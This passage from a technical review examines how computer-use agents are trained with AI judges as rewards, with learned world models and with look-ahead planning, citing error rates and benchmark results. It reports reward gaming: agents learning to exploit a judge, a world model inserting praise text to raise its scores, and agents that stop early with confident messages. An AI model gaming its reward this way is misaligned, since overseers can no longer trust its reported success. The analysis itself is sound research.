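|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 22.9% | 30.2% | Not applicable |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis (another judge) | 22.5% | 25.6% | 2.9 points |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 4.2 points |

The last column suggests that agents did learn to exploit CUAJudge. The number of tasks may be one reason for the difference from ACuRL. Wan and colleagues used only 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each part of OSWorld, so an agent had many chances to discover a mistake the judge makes on a particular task. ACuRL replaces its tasks before the agent has practised them for long.

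OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise but some of the lowest scores, so resisting exploitation wasn't enough to produce a good agent. SeekJudge beat the checkers by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of about 1.15 points. The agents that learned from checkers did better on the practised tasks but worse on new ones. A reward that distinguishes better and worse failures may teach more general skills than a plain pass or fail. That can't be the whole explanation, because SeekJudge's plain verdicts also beat the checkers in a smaller experiment on Impress.

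### False positives and false negatives in training

An older system, described by Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, also generated its own tasks and scored attempts with a judge. Yang and colleagues trained agents with different versions of the judge and tested them on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and the media player VLC. The two middle columns follow from the precision and recall that they measured against human labels:

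| What the judge used | Successes passed, per 100 successes | Failures passed, per 100 successes | Agent's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 62 | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's own text | 75 | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with four unanimous votes | 51 | 32 | 27.2% |

The strictest judge produced the best agent, even though it missed half the successes. The judge that correctly passed the most successes produced the worst agent, because the agent's text also led it to pass many more failures. Training stayed stable in all of these runs, but false positives seem to have lowered the final score.

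These score differences are small, and both kinds of error changed at once. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tests each kind separately by adding random errors to the rewards of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A 10 percent rate of false negatives lowered the model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while the same rate of false positives lowered it to 46.8. That model wasn't a computer-use agent, but the direction is the same.

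ZeroGUI's agent also got worse at recognising impossible tasks. OSWorld has 30 of these, which the agent should report as impossible. The published scores imply that it handled about 27 of them correctly before training and 21 afterwards, while its success rate on the other tasks rose from 11.3 to 15.8 percent. Yang and colleagues suspect that false positives made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacked the knowledge of the software needed to identify impossible tasks. Adding impossible tasks to the practice set reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

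### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows how often a judge is wrong, a formula can adjust the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with a small judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. They built 7,560 tasks across Windows, macOS and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's errors against correct labels. On Linux, it missed about 52 percent of successes and passed about 25 percent of failures. Training then applied to each verdict the formula that recovers a true success rate from an observed one:

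corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

where the verdict is 1 or 0. With the Linux error rates, a pass becomes +3.30 and a fail becomes −1.12. A true success passes 48 percent of the time, so on average it earns 0.48 × 3.30 − 0.52 × 1.12, or about 1. A true failure earns 0 on average. The corrected rewards are therefore right on average, although each one may still be wrong.

The trained agents had these success rates on three public tests:

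| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One model per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One model per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts of this weak judge improved the agents on every test, and the corrected rewards did better in all six comparisons. The paper's conclusion says that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but its results show a gain of at least 10 points.

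The correction only replaces every 1 with one number and every 0 with another, without identifying which verdicts are wrong, so it is hard to see why it should help so much. It has no effect under the group comparison that most systems here use, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the adjustment. If two of eight attempts pass, for example, each of the two has an advantage of +1.73 with or without the correction.

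Sumyk and Kosovan trained with PPO, which estimates the expected reward instead of comparing rewards within a group. They acknowledge that the correction shouldn't matter on average there either, though it can affect stability. It should matter most when one model learns from several systems with different error rates, because it puts their rewards on a common scale. Yet the gains in that case were at most 2 points, compared with up to 8.5 for the separate models. The larger gains may come from the changed size of the updates, or from chance. Sumyk and Kosovan don't report repeated runs, and they didn't train an agent on correct rewards to show how much the judge's errors hurt performance.

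*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for what random errors do under group comparison. The average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of incorrect ones by

(1 − FNR − FPR) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. At a true success rate of 10 percent, a perfect judge gives a difference of 3.33, and a judge with the Linux error rates gives 0.51. Training still favours correct attempts, but with about 15 percent of the strength. If the two error rates add up to 1, the agent learns nothing, and if they exceed 1, training favours failures. Rescaling the rewards can't restore the lost information, so the developer needs either a better judge or many more attempts.

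These formulas also assume that errors are random and that their rates stay fixed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small set of labelled examples, and leaves rates that vary with the task or change during training to future work. But judges' mistakes follow a pattern. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges and found that the most common error for every one was passing an incomplete task. The judges also tended to fail on the same attempts, so a majority vote of the three best was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. If an agent learns to stop early with a confident message, the judge will keep passing it, even if the developer carefully measured the average error rates beforehand.

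### One validator in four roles

A judge that can recognise a mistake can often suggest what the agent should have done. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) used one validator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four ways to correct specific mistakes by Holo3, H Company's specialised agent. The validator reads the current screenshot, judges whether the task is complete and recommends the next action. The agent worked in resettable copies of five websites.

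On the copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent sometimes placed the right order and then kept going until it had placed another. These were the effects of each use of the validator:

| Role | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Hint during the attempt | The agent realised that it had already placed the order |
| Reward alone | After training, the agent chose to stop on 0% of the screens where it should |
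| Teacher alone, with the agent imitating the recommended action | It stopped on 100% of them |
| Teacher and reward together | It stopped on 97% of them |
| Gate, which lets the agent stop only if the validator agrees | It blocked stops that came too early |

The reward made the harmful second click less common but failed to teach the agent to stop. The agent never chose to stop in the 15 examples from before training, so there was no correct action to reinforce. Training it to imitate examples of stopping could teach that action directly.

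The test behind the 100 percent score used only screens where stopping was right, so an agent that always stopped would get the same score. With little training data, the agent did start stopping too early. The gate is meant to fix this, but Sahu and Pandey support it with only three correct completion verdicts and don't measure how often the gated agent stops at the right time. Hints also failed on the copy of the job site Indeed, where the agent treated a filter as already on when it wasn't and didn't follow the validator's advice, even when given the exact place to click.

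The validator chose the test screens, taught the agent what to do on them and defined the right answer, so these percentages mainly show that the agent learned to copy the validator. Independent checkers graded whole tasks. On the copy of LinkedIn, the agent had been sending connection requests without the required note. It completed 0 of 15 attempts before training and 8 of 20 after. On Fiverr and on the copy of Shopify, training on one mistake didn't raise the number of completed tasks, because other mistakes still stopped the agent.

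Results also varied greatly between training runs. Five runs trained the agent to click the Indeed filter, and its success rates on the test screens were 0, 24, 76, 81 and 86 percent. An earlier draft of the paper concluded from a failed run that training couldn't fix this mistake. Scores on whole tests vary less than the success rate of a single action. Their standard deviation was about 2 points in Wan and colleagues' repeated runs, which is still enough to reverse many of the small differences that other projects report from one run.

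### Drifting towards tasks the judge passes

The strongest argument for self-generated tasks is that they need few inputs. ACuRL requires only an application it can run and reset, and sample files are optional. KAlgebra had no sample files and still showed one of the largest gains. Writing and testing 256 new checkers each round would take a team far longer.

But in this kind of training, a judge's errors affect both the rewards and the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent never saves its work, and the judge can't tell from the screenshots. All eight attempts pass, so their rewards are equal and training doesn't correct the habit. The 100 percent success rate also counts as mastery of the task, so GPT-5 writes harder ones, and the agent doesn't save its work on those either.

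The agent could also drift towards work that the judge passes too easily. ACuRL is partly protected because it doesn't train GPT-5 to write tasks that the agent will pass, and because a high pass rate leads to harder tasks. A system that also trains the task writer would need other safeguards. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) warns that task generators can narrow their range to what the agent has already mastered, and that small judging errors can build up over many rounds. The evidence for both warnings is largely indirect, since existing systems run for only a few rounds, as ACuRL did with three.

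In the worst case, the reward keeps rising while the agent learns nothing useful. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a judge gave a robot more and more reward for a nut-assembly task it never completed. ACuRL's agents did improve on outside tests, but a company with an unfamiliar application won't have such a test. It could write checkers for a few dozen of the generated tasks and keep those tasks out of training. If the judge passes more of the agent's attempts at these tasks as training continues but the checkers don't, the agent is learning to satisfy the judge without completing the tasks.

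## Qwen-AgentWorld: a learned model in place of the software

ACuRL needs an application that a developer can install and reset. Developers outside a bank can't install its website, and a search engine is too large to copy. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes using a learned world model in such cases, which predicts what the software will show after each action. The agent practices mostly on these predictions, so a mistaken payment moves no real money. It uses the real software only occasionally, to test what it has learned and to collect data that improves the world model.

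Alibaba's Qwen team built a model of this kind, Qwen-AgentWorld, in versions with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained inside the model improved on several outside tests, in one case by more than an agent that practised with the real service. But these agents worked through tool calls and web searches, and none practised operating software through a screen.

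### Predicting the next screen

Real software has a hidden state, such as its files and databases, but a learned world model keeps none. It predicts the next observation from the record of the attempt so far:

predicted oₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, a₁ to aₜ are the actions, and c is a written prompt. The prompt names the kind of system and the available actions. It can also describe the starting state and specify how the simulated system should behave.

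Qwen-AgentWorld covers seven kinds of environment. Three have screens: Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The other four are terminal commands, software engineering, web search, and calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to services such as databases.

Qwen-AgentWorld represents even screens as text, reading and writing accessibility trees and similar lists of what is on the screen instead of pixels. Text suits a language model, but an agent can't use these screens to practise reading a chart or recognising an unlabelled icon. The Qwen team lists adding screenshots as future work.

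In one of the team's examples, an agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone's product page. The world model writes the next screen as HTML, which a browser renders as a checkout sheet. Suppose the product was a desk lamp at $24.99 and the agent had set the quantity to 2. (These details are invented.) The predicted sheet then combines three kinds of content:

| Part of the predicted screen | Where it comes from |
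|---|---|
| Desk lamp, quantity 2, subtotal $49.98 | The earlier screens and actions |
| Sections for address and payment, and a "Place order" button | Checkout pages in the training data |
| The delivery address, the saved card and a $5.99 shipping fee | A guess, unless the prompt supplies them |

Only the first row has a single right answer that the model could work out. When the Qwen team grades predictions, it requires an exact match for such content and accepts plausible values for details the model couldn't know. But the model's later predictions must be consistent with its earlier guesses. If the agent opens its order ten steps later, the same address has to appear.

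### Three stages of training

The training data includes more than 10 million recorded trajectories. The Qwen team ran agents on generated tasks on Ubuntu, macOS and Android machines, collected public terminal recordings and tool logs, and reused records from its own agent development. The team removed the agents' reasoning, leaving only the actions and what followed them.

The first stage continues ordinary language-model training. The model learns to predict the text of each observation. It also trains on text about subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's records system takes medical knowledge. Many steps teach little, such as those where a tool repeats its input, so training ignores 95 percent of the text in the most repetitive steps. The team also removed screen recordings in which an action changed nothing, since these would teach the model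 to copy the previous screen. As a result, the model may seldom predict a slow page or a click that does nothing, and agents need practice with both.

In the second stage, the model learns to reason in writing before it predicts. A general reasoning model produced three attempts at each of 10,250 cases. A judge picked the best attempt at each, and the team dropped cases whose best attempt was poor, which left 7,094 examples.

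The third stage is reinforcement learning on a pool of 92,308 examples, about 28 percent of them from the three environments with screens. In this stage, each attempt is a single predicted observation. A judge scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. Programs also check some of the predictions, and the team gives the judge's scores nine times the weight of the programs' checks.

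Other rewards worked badly. One relied on a judge to distinguish the prediction from the real observation. When a prediction was nearly perfect, the judge's choice was effectively random, so training often penalized the best predictions and the model barely improved.

The world model also learned to hack its reward by inserting praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge gave such text higher scores. The program checks helped counter this, as did telling the judge to require exact matches wherever the right content was known.

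The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own test of 2,170 real observations, up from 54.7 before this training and about level with GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 59.7 on the three environments with screens and came fifth, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.1 and three other models.

A separate set of program checks tested whether the model's output still reflects earlier changes, such as an edited file or a new setting. The larger model passed 82 percent of these checks on websites and 57 percent on desktops. On Android it passed 65 percent, down from 74 percent before the training. The team chose cases likely to expose errors, so ordinary steps probably go wrong less often. The paper's text ranks the larger model second on the program checks overall, but the paper's figures place it fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

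### Training agents inside the predictions

The Qwen team trained agents with 35 billion parameters in three simulated settings and tested them outside the simulation:

| Practice inside the model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks on OpenClaw, an agent platform | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| The same | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Calls to outside tools | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
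| The same | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Web search | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |

Of these tests, MCPMark comes closest to screen-operated software, since some of its tasks have the agent control a browser through tool calls. On one group of browser tasks, the score rose from 33.3 to 38.1 percent, which is consistent with one more success in 21 tasks. On the other group, it stayed at zero. OpenClaw's tasks also include some browser automation, but the team doesn't report those results separately. Qwen-AgentWorld can simulate phones, websites and desktops, but nobody has yet shown that an agent gets better at using them by practising in the simulations.

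Scoring differed across the three settings. For OpenClaw, the team generated about 4,000 environments from a small set of real recordings and listed the expected final conditions for each task. The simulated record determined whether an attempt met them. For tool calls, the simulator's instructions specified the final state that counted as success.

Web search had a firmer basis because the correct answers came from a database, not from the simulator that invented the search results. The team built about 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 invented rows, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. A database query produced each answer, and a model then wrote a question to fit it. Because the facts were fictional, the agent couldn't answer from memory or later mistake them for real knowledge. The team then tested the agent on real questions with WideSearch, which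 measures how accurately an agent fills in a table with information from the web.

Only the search experiment included a comparison with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the fictional worlds reached 50.3 on WideSearch, and the same model trained with the live engine reached 45.6. But the simulator had instructions to "tease information without fully answering" in its search results, which forced the agent to open pages. That agent went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4, while the one using the live engine dropped to 1.5.

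So the gain may come from harder practice and not from the learned model. A developer could make practice just as hard by shortening the results from a live search engine. The Qwen team doesn't report a training run that does this.

The choice of simulator mattered. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, simulated the OpenClaw environments instead, the agent gained 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and nothing on QwenClawBench.

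### Faults on purpose

Every predicted observation takes a call to a large model, and the desktop examples average about 25,000 tokens of history. The Qwen team doesn't present the model as a way to use less compute than real software. It argues that exact fidelity isn't the only aim, because a developer can also use plain language to make the simulated system behave in ways that real systems rarely do. One prompt describes a computer with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package should download normally and then fail while unpacking.

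In the experiment with outside tools, the simulator was instructed to return occasional errors, split results across several pages and let batch operations partly fail. Without these instructions, practice in the simulator lowered the Tool Decathlon score from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised the MCPMark score only from 21.5 to 24.6. With them, the scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8.

Some of the improvement may come from a more faithful simulator rather than from the deliberate faults, because the instructions also told the simulator what format to respond in and what the correct final state was. Qwen-AgentWorld attributes the poor result without instructions to a simulator that knew too little to respond faithfully. A third run, with the same information but no faults, would show how much of the improvement came from better fidelity.

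Accidental faults in a simulator can still do harm, even when developers use deliberate ones for training. A developer who makes a simulated payment fail knows it failed and can reward the agent for noticing. But if the simulator wrongly shows a failed payment as complete, the agent may earn a reward for work it didn't do. Developers can also script faults into copies built from code, where the rest of the software keeps working correctly.

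### Gains on websites and desktops

Other projects have used predicted environments to improve agents on real websites and desktops. *WebWorld* (2026), also from the Qwen team, trained a simulator on more than a million interactions with the open web. The simulator can model visits of more than 30 steps. A 14-billion-parameter agent trained on trajectories generated in the simulator gained 9.2 percent on WebArena, roughly matching GPT-4o.

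In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate interface states and the transitions between them. One version of their system, UI-Simulator, concentrates on the tasks likely to teach the agent most. An agent based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained with that version matched the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is a modest standard because both models are old.

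*DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents by reinforcement learning with a world model, so it is the closest of these to what Yang proposes. Its 8-billion-parameter agent had the highest score on 10 of 13 live websites from the WebVoyager test. Its average across the sites, weighted equally, was about 35 percent, compared with 31 percent for WebRL, another reinforcement learning method, 29 percent for GPT-4o and 4 percent for an untrained Llama model of the same size. On GitHub, though, it scored 11.2 percent, lower than every other system except the untrained model. These figures compare whole methods, so they can't show whether practice on predicted pages was better or worse than the same practice on real ones.

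The most direct evidence for desktop software comes from *AutoGUIWorld* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which predicts pixels. (This is a different Yang again.) It uses an image generator as the world model:

1. The system describes a desktop or browser, and the image generator draws the first screenshot.
2. A language model writes a task that fits the screenshot.
3. A planner lists all the actions and the visible effect that each should have.
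4. The image generator edits the screenshot to show each effect in turn.
5. Another model marks where each click should land.
6. A checking model, Gemini, inspects every step, and the system repairs or discards the faulty ones.

This produced 79,266 training examples without running any of the applications. A model with 35 billion parameters learned to imitate the planned actions and then worked in real software:

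| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard, without its Lean tasks | 14.0% | 32.2% |

The ScienceBoard gain is 26 tasks out of 143, far more than chance would produce. This is also the most useful result, because specialised scientific programs are the hardest to install and configure.

But part of the improvement may come from learning how to respond in this particular setup, which left out written reasoning. The model started at only 33.0 percent on OSWorld, while CUA-Gym reports 54.5 percent for the same model before training, on the corrected version of the test. AutoGUIWorld's model remained below that even after training.

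Generating more training data for an application evidently doesn't guarantee better performance in it. Chrome supplied 44 percent of the training examples, yet the score on OSWorld's Chrome tasks fell from 39.0 to 26.0 percent, and on the Windows test it fell from 11.2 percent to zero.

AutoGUIWorld doesn't need to score attempts, because its agent makes none during training. The planner chooses the actions before the later screens exist, and the agent copies them. Nearly every generated trajectory ends in success, so the agent sees few examples of mistakes and how to recover from them. An agent learning by trial and error would make mistakes constantly, and the world model would have to predict their consequences correctly.

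### How errors add up

AutoGUIWorld also offers a rare measurement of how often a simulated screen is wrong. After setting aside steps with an invalid action or a wrong target, Gemini found that 2.08 percent of 39,351 generated transitions didn't match the action. That is about 98 percent fidelity per step. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that a run of n steps contains no error is pⁿ:

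| Fidelity per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |

The last column uses the average number of tool calls in an OSWorld 2.0 task. At 98 percent fidelity, almost every simulated attempt of that length would contain at least one error.

Errors aren't independent in practice. If they cluster in a few difficult applications, more than 36 percent of the 50-step runs will be free of errors. An early error can also cause later ones, but this only adds errors to runs that already have one, so it doesn't reduce the number of error-free runs.

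The error rate also varied by the kind of action, from 0.67 percent for clicks to 6.35 percent for typing, 7.09 percent for scrolling and 7.58 percent for dragging. At these rates, a ten-step run with six clicks, three typed entries and one scroll would be free of errors only about 73 percent of the time. When typing went wrong, the image generator sometimes substituted a different command or number from the one the agent had entered. In other cases it drew the finished document, including formatting that the agent hadn't yet applied.

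Measurements of whole runs also show errors compounding. In *PAN 2*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a model that generates video of the physical world from written actions. The model got 75.1 percent of steps right but only 34.0 percent of complete plans. Across six models, a curve that assumes errors compound fitted the relationship between the two figures almost exactly. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accordingly distinguish a predictor, which handles one step, from a simulator, whose chained predictions still obey the rules of the system.

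Errors do damage when they change what an action appears to achieve. A single error needn't ruin an attempt, since the agent learns nothing false from, for example, a misdrawn icon in the corner of the screen.

### No file to open, no rules to consult

In the expenses task described earlier, the checker opens the spreadsheet on disk to see whether the agent saved the total. A simulated computer has no disk. A developer could ask the world model to predict what the saved file contains, but the same model also predicted the screens. If its predictions no longer reflect that the agent never saved, it may predict a file with the right total. The agent then earns the reward and learns that saving is unnecessary.

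For this reason, Yang's definition of a world model includes a learned model of rewards as well as one of the software. The reward model supplies a score, but that score is another AI judgment with its own errors, based on screens that may also be wrong.

The fictional search worlds suggest a better arrangement, in which ordinary code stores the facts that decide success and the learned model generates everything around them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists such combinations of code and learned models among promising research directions. These combinations are harder to build for a desktop, where almost any click can change something that affects success.

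A world model may also miss rules specific to software that wasn't in its training data. Suppose a company's contract system requires a second approval for anything above $50,000. A model trained on many similar systems can predict a believable approval page, but nothing in its training data specifies this company's rule. The agent could then practise approving large contracts with one click and succeed every time in the simulation.

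A detailed prompt can supply some of what is missing. The Qwen team found that practice helped much less when the simulator wasn't given a detailed enough starting state. The OpenClaw gains are encouraging because the world model had never trained on that platform. But the team started from real recordings of OpenClaw tasks, and those tasks involve familiar things such as email, files and schedules. A company with unusual software would need its own recordings and a written account of rules that its employees may never have written down.

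It would also struggle to find out how wrong the simulation was. In their survey, Li, Jin and colleagues found established methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but little research on measuring how closely it resembles the real system.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The Qwen team also appeals to a theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent.

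As a simplified example, suppose an upload button works 80 percent of the time, and an agent is about to click it 100 times. Before it starts, it must bet either on at least k successful uploads or on fewer than k. A capable agent bets on at least k when k is 60 and on fewer than k when k is 95, and it switches at around 80. Anyone who watches its choices can work out the button's success rate, so the agent must contain that information in some form.

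*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, as computer-use agents do.

According to the theorem, an agent that becomes general enough must contain a model of its software environment, even if it practised only in real software. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that developers should train agents inside a learned world model. It also doesn't show that good prediction leads to good decisions, only that a capable agent must be able to predict. The Qwen team nevertheless cites it to support the claim that an agent able to predict the results of its actions can do no worse than one that can't. That claim may be reasonable, but it needs separate evidence.

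The Qwen-AgentWorld team trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict observations, with no practice at carrying out tasks, and the model then did better on seven tests of agents. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 62.3 to 71.3 percent on a test of function calls. None of the seven tests measures how well an agent operates software through a screen.

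## An experiment with perfect foresight: what better prediction adds

A world model that predicts the wrong screen can mislead an agent. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a nearly perfect one would help. They ran each action an agent was considering on a copy of the computer, so that a judge could see the real next screens before choosing. This foresight made almost no difference when the agent and the judge also had a tutorial for the task.

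Qwen-AgentWorld trained its agents inside a world model. In this experiment, an already trained agent looks at the likely results of several actions while it works, which researchers call look-ahead planning.

### Predicting the result of a click

An agent on a live website can't try an order button and then go back. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, proposed simulating actions before taking them. In their system, WebDreamer, the agent suggests several actions, and a language model describes in words how each would change the page. A judge scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the agent takes the action with the highest average score.

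With GPT-4o making the predictions, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6 to 23.6 percent on VisualWebArena and from 26 to 37 percent on 100 live-website tasks. Tree search, which carries out the actions and then resets the site, reached 26.2 percent on VisualWebArena but took 9 to 12 times as long as an agent without look-ahead. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as that agent.

Gu and colleagues also had the judge score actions without any predicted pages, which helped only a little. This is evidence that the predictions themselves matter, although, judging from the published scores, WebDreamer's total gain on that part of the test was only 8 tasks out of 114. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, because the model simulated clicks on things that the predicted page didn't contain.

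Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tried to make longer predictions more reliable by giving the world model tutorials for the software. Without a tutorial, language models' plans matched the documented procedure 50 to 65 percent of the time. With one, they matched 85 to 95 percent of the time. On 87 OSWorld tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had these success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
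| Agent alone | 28.5% |
| Agent with tutorials | 27.8% |
| WebDreamer | 31.2% |
| R-WoM | 38.5% |

R-WoM combines tutorials, a judge and predictions. None of the other methods had both tutorials and a judge, so the predictions may have contributed nothing to its lead.

### Replacing predictions with real screens

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing comparison. Their agent proposes three possible next actions and a judge picks one, whereas the judges in earlier sections decide whether a finished attempt succeeded. The same Qwen model proposes and judges the actions, without having been trained as a judge.

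The experiment used 360 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and all 169 from ScienceBoard, and paired each task with a tutorial. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, people found a tutorial online and followed it to confirm that it worked. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other tutorials after searching the web and looking at each task's starting screen.

Perfect foresight works as follows at each step:

1. The system saves the complete state of the virtual machine and restores it on three other machines.
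2. Each copy carries out one of the three proposed actions. To look further ahead, the agent continues on each copy for one or two more actions.
3. The judge compares the resulting screenshots and picks a proposal.
4. The original machine carries out only the first action of that proposal.

Only about 1 percent of the copies' screens differed from the original machine's screen after the same action, mostly because a web page's colours or advertisements had changed.

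These are the success rates, with a limit of 50 steps on OSWorld. Predictions and real screens both extend three steps ahead:

| What the agent had | OSWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | OSWorld, Qwen3-VL-32B | OSWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceBoard, Qwen3-VL-32B | ScienceBoard, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 34.5% | 44.9% | 65.7% | 14.8% | 29.0% |
| Judge | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% | 18.3% | 30.4% |
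| Tutorial | 45.6% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 36.1% | 44.2% |
| Tutorial and judge | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| The same, with R-WoM's predictions | 39.3% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 33.7% | 44.8% |
| The same, with real screens | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% | 42.4% | 49.9% |

Real screens added between 0.6 and 2.2 points to a tutorial and a judge, and none of these gains is statistically significant. R-WoM's text predictions lowered success by 3.5 to 7.5 points in four of the five columns. Better prediction therefore did matter in one sense, because it avoided the harm that bad predictions caused. (The real screens were also pictures and the predictions were text, which may account for some of the difference.)

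A small benefit could still exist. Qwen3-VL-32B's 57.4 percent is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so that comparison could easily miss a true gain of two or three points.

### Foresight without a tutorial

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-32B without tutorials on OSWorld. This table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the judge could see real future screens:

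| | 15-step limit, one step ahead | 15-step limit, two steps ahead | 50-step limit, one step ahead | 50-step limit, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | +0.9 | +4.2 | −0.6 | +3.2 |
| Tutorial | −2.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Seeing two steps ahead helped when there was no tutorial. The 15-step results are more convincing because their scores varied less between runs. Seeing one step ahead barely helped even without a tutorial, perhaps because opening the right menu and opening the wrong one both look like progress until the next click.

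The text predictions helped less. Without tutorials, R-WoM's predictions raised success by 0.4 to 2.0 points over a judge alone. WebDreamer's lowered it by 2.4 to 3.7 points with the 15-step limit and made almost no difference with 50 steps. WebDreamer was designed for websites and GPT-4o, so its poor performance on desktops with a smaller model doesn't refute the original result.

A tutorial can replace foresight because it already describes what each action should lead to. It also improves the proposed actions, whereas foresight can only help choose among them. For Qwen3-VL-32B with a judge and 50 steps, the tutorials added 10 points, about three times as much as two steps of foresight with real screens.

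But these tutorials are unusually helpful because Gemini wrote most of them for the exact task, naming the files and buttons on the screen. The agent therefore also benefited from a stronger model's planning. A tutorial can also begin with the word "Infeasible", and the agent has instructions to give up when it does. On OSWorld's impossible tasks, this gives the agent the answer, which may account for part of the benefit.

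On the 110 tasks that had both kinds of tutorial, Qwen3-VL-32B with a judge had a success rate of 74.5 percent with the human-checked tutorials and 75.0 percent with Gemini's. Most of these tasks involve common software with plenty of online documentation. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test private software documented only in a company's own files, where a tutorial could be much worse and foresight more valuable.

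### A trip to Neptune

Foresight did help when a tutorial was incomplete. One task in the astronomy program Celestia was to travel to Neptune within five steps. The tutorial's instructions were to select Neptune in a list and then press G, right-click or double-click, but they left out that G works only after a click on the main view.

Without foresight, the agent pressed G, stayed at Earth and ran out of steps. With foresight, the three copies tried all three options. Pressing G made the list jump to the dwarf planet Gonggong, and double-clicking opened a list of Neptune's moons. Right-clicking opened a menu with a "Goto" command, so the judge chose that option, and the agent arrived in four steps.

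Looking two steps ahead raised success on Celestia's 33 tasks by 13 percentage points, or about four tasks, for both Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3.8-27B. On the 26 tasks in Lean, a program for writing computer-checked proofs, it lowered success by 15 points for the first model and 12 for the second, or three to four tasks. The small average effect on ScienceBoard therefore seems to combine a real benefit in some programs with harm in others. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but both models improved in Celestia and got worse in Lean.

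Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the losses in Lean, but they note that an action's effects are harder to see in a crowded interface, such as a code editor, than when a website opens or a new file appears.

### Seeing the result and misjudging it

To find out why foresight didn't help more, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini sort 2,116 failed OSWorld attempts that had used real future screens into nine categories. On a sample that people had also labelled, Gemini agreed with them about the main cause 90 percent of the time.

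The most common problem was failing to recognise whether the task was complete. In one attempt, the agent had to reopen the last closed browser tab. It pressed the right keys and the tab came back. It could then have declared the task finished, but the judge chose to press the same keys again because their effect looked like success and stopping "does nothing".

Foresight is poorly suited to deciding when to stop. Stopping produces no new screen for the judge to inspect, and the result of another click doesn't show whether the work was already done. The judge also saw only screenshots, which may not show whether a file was saved. VeriCUA's inspections would supply that evidence, but nobody has combined them with this kind of foresight.

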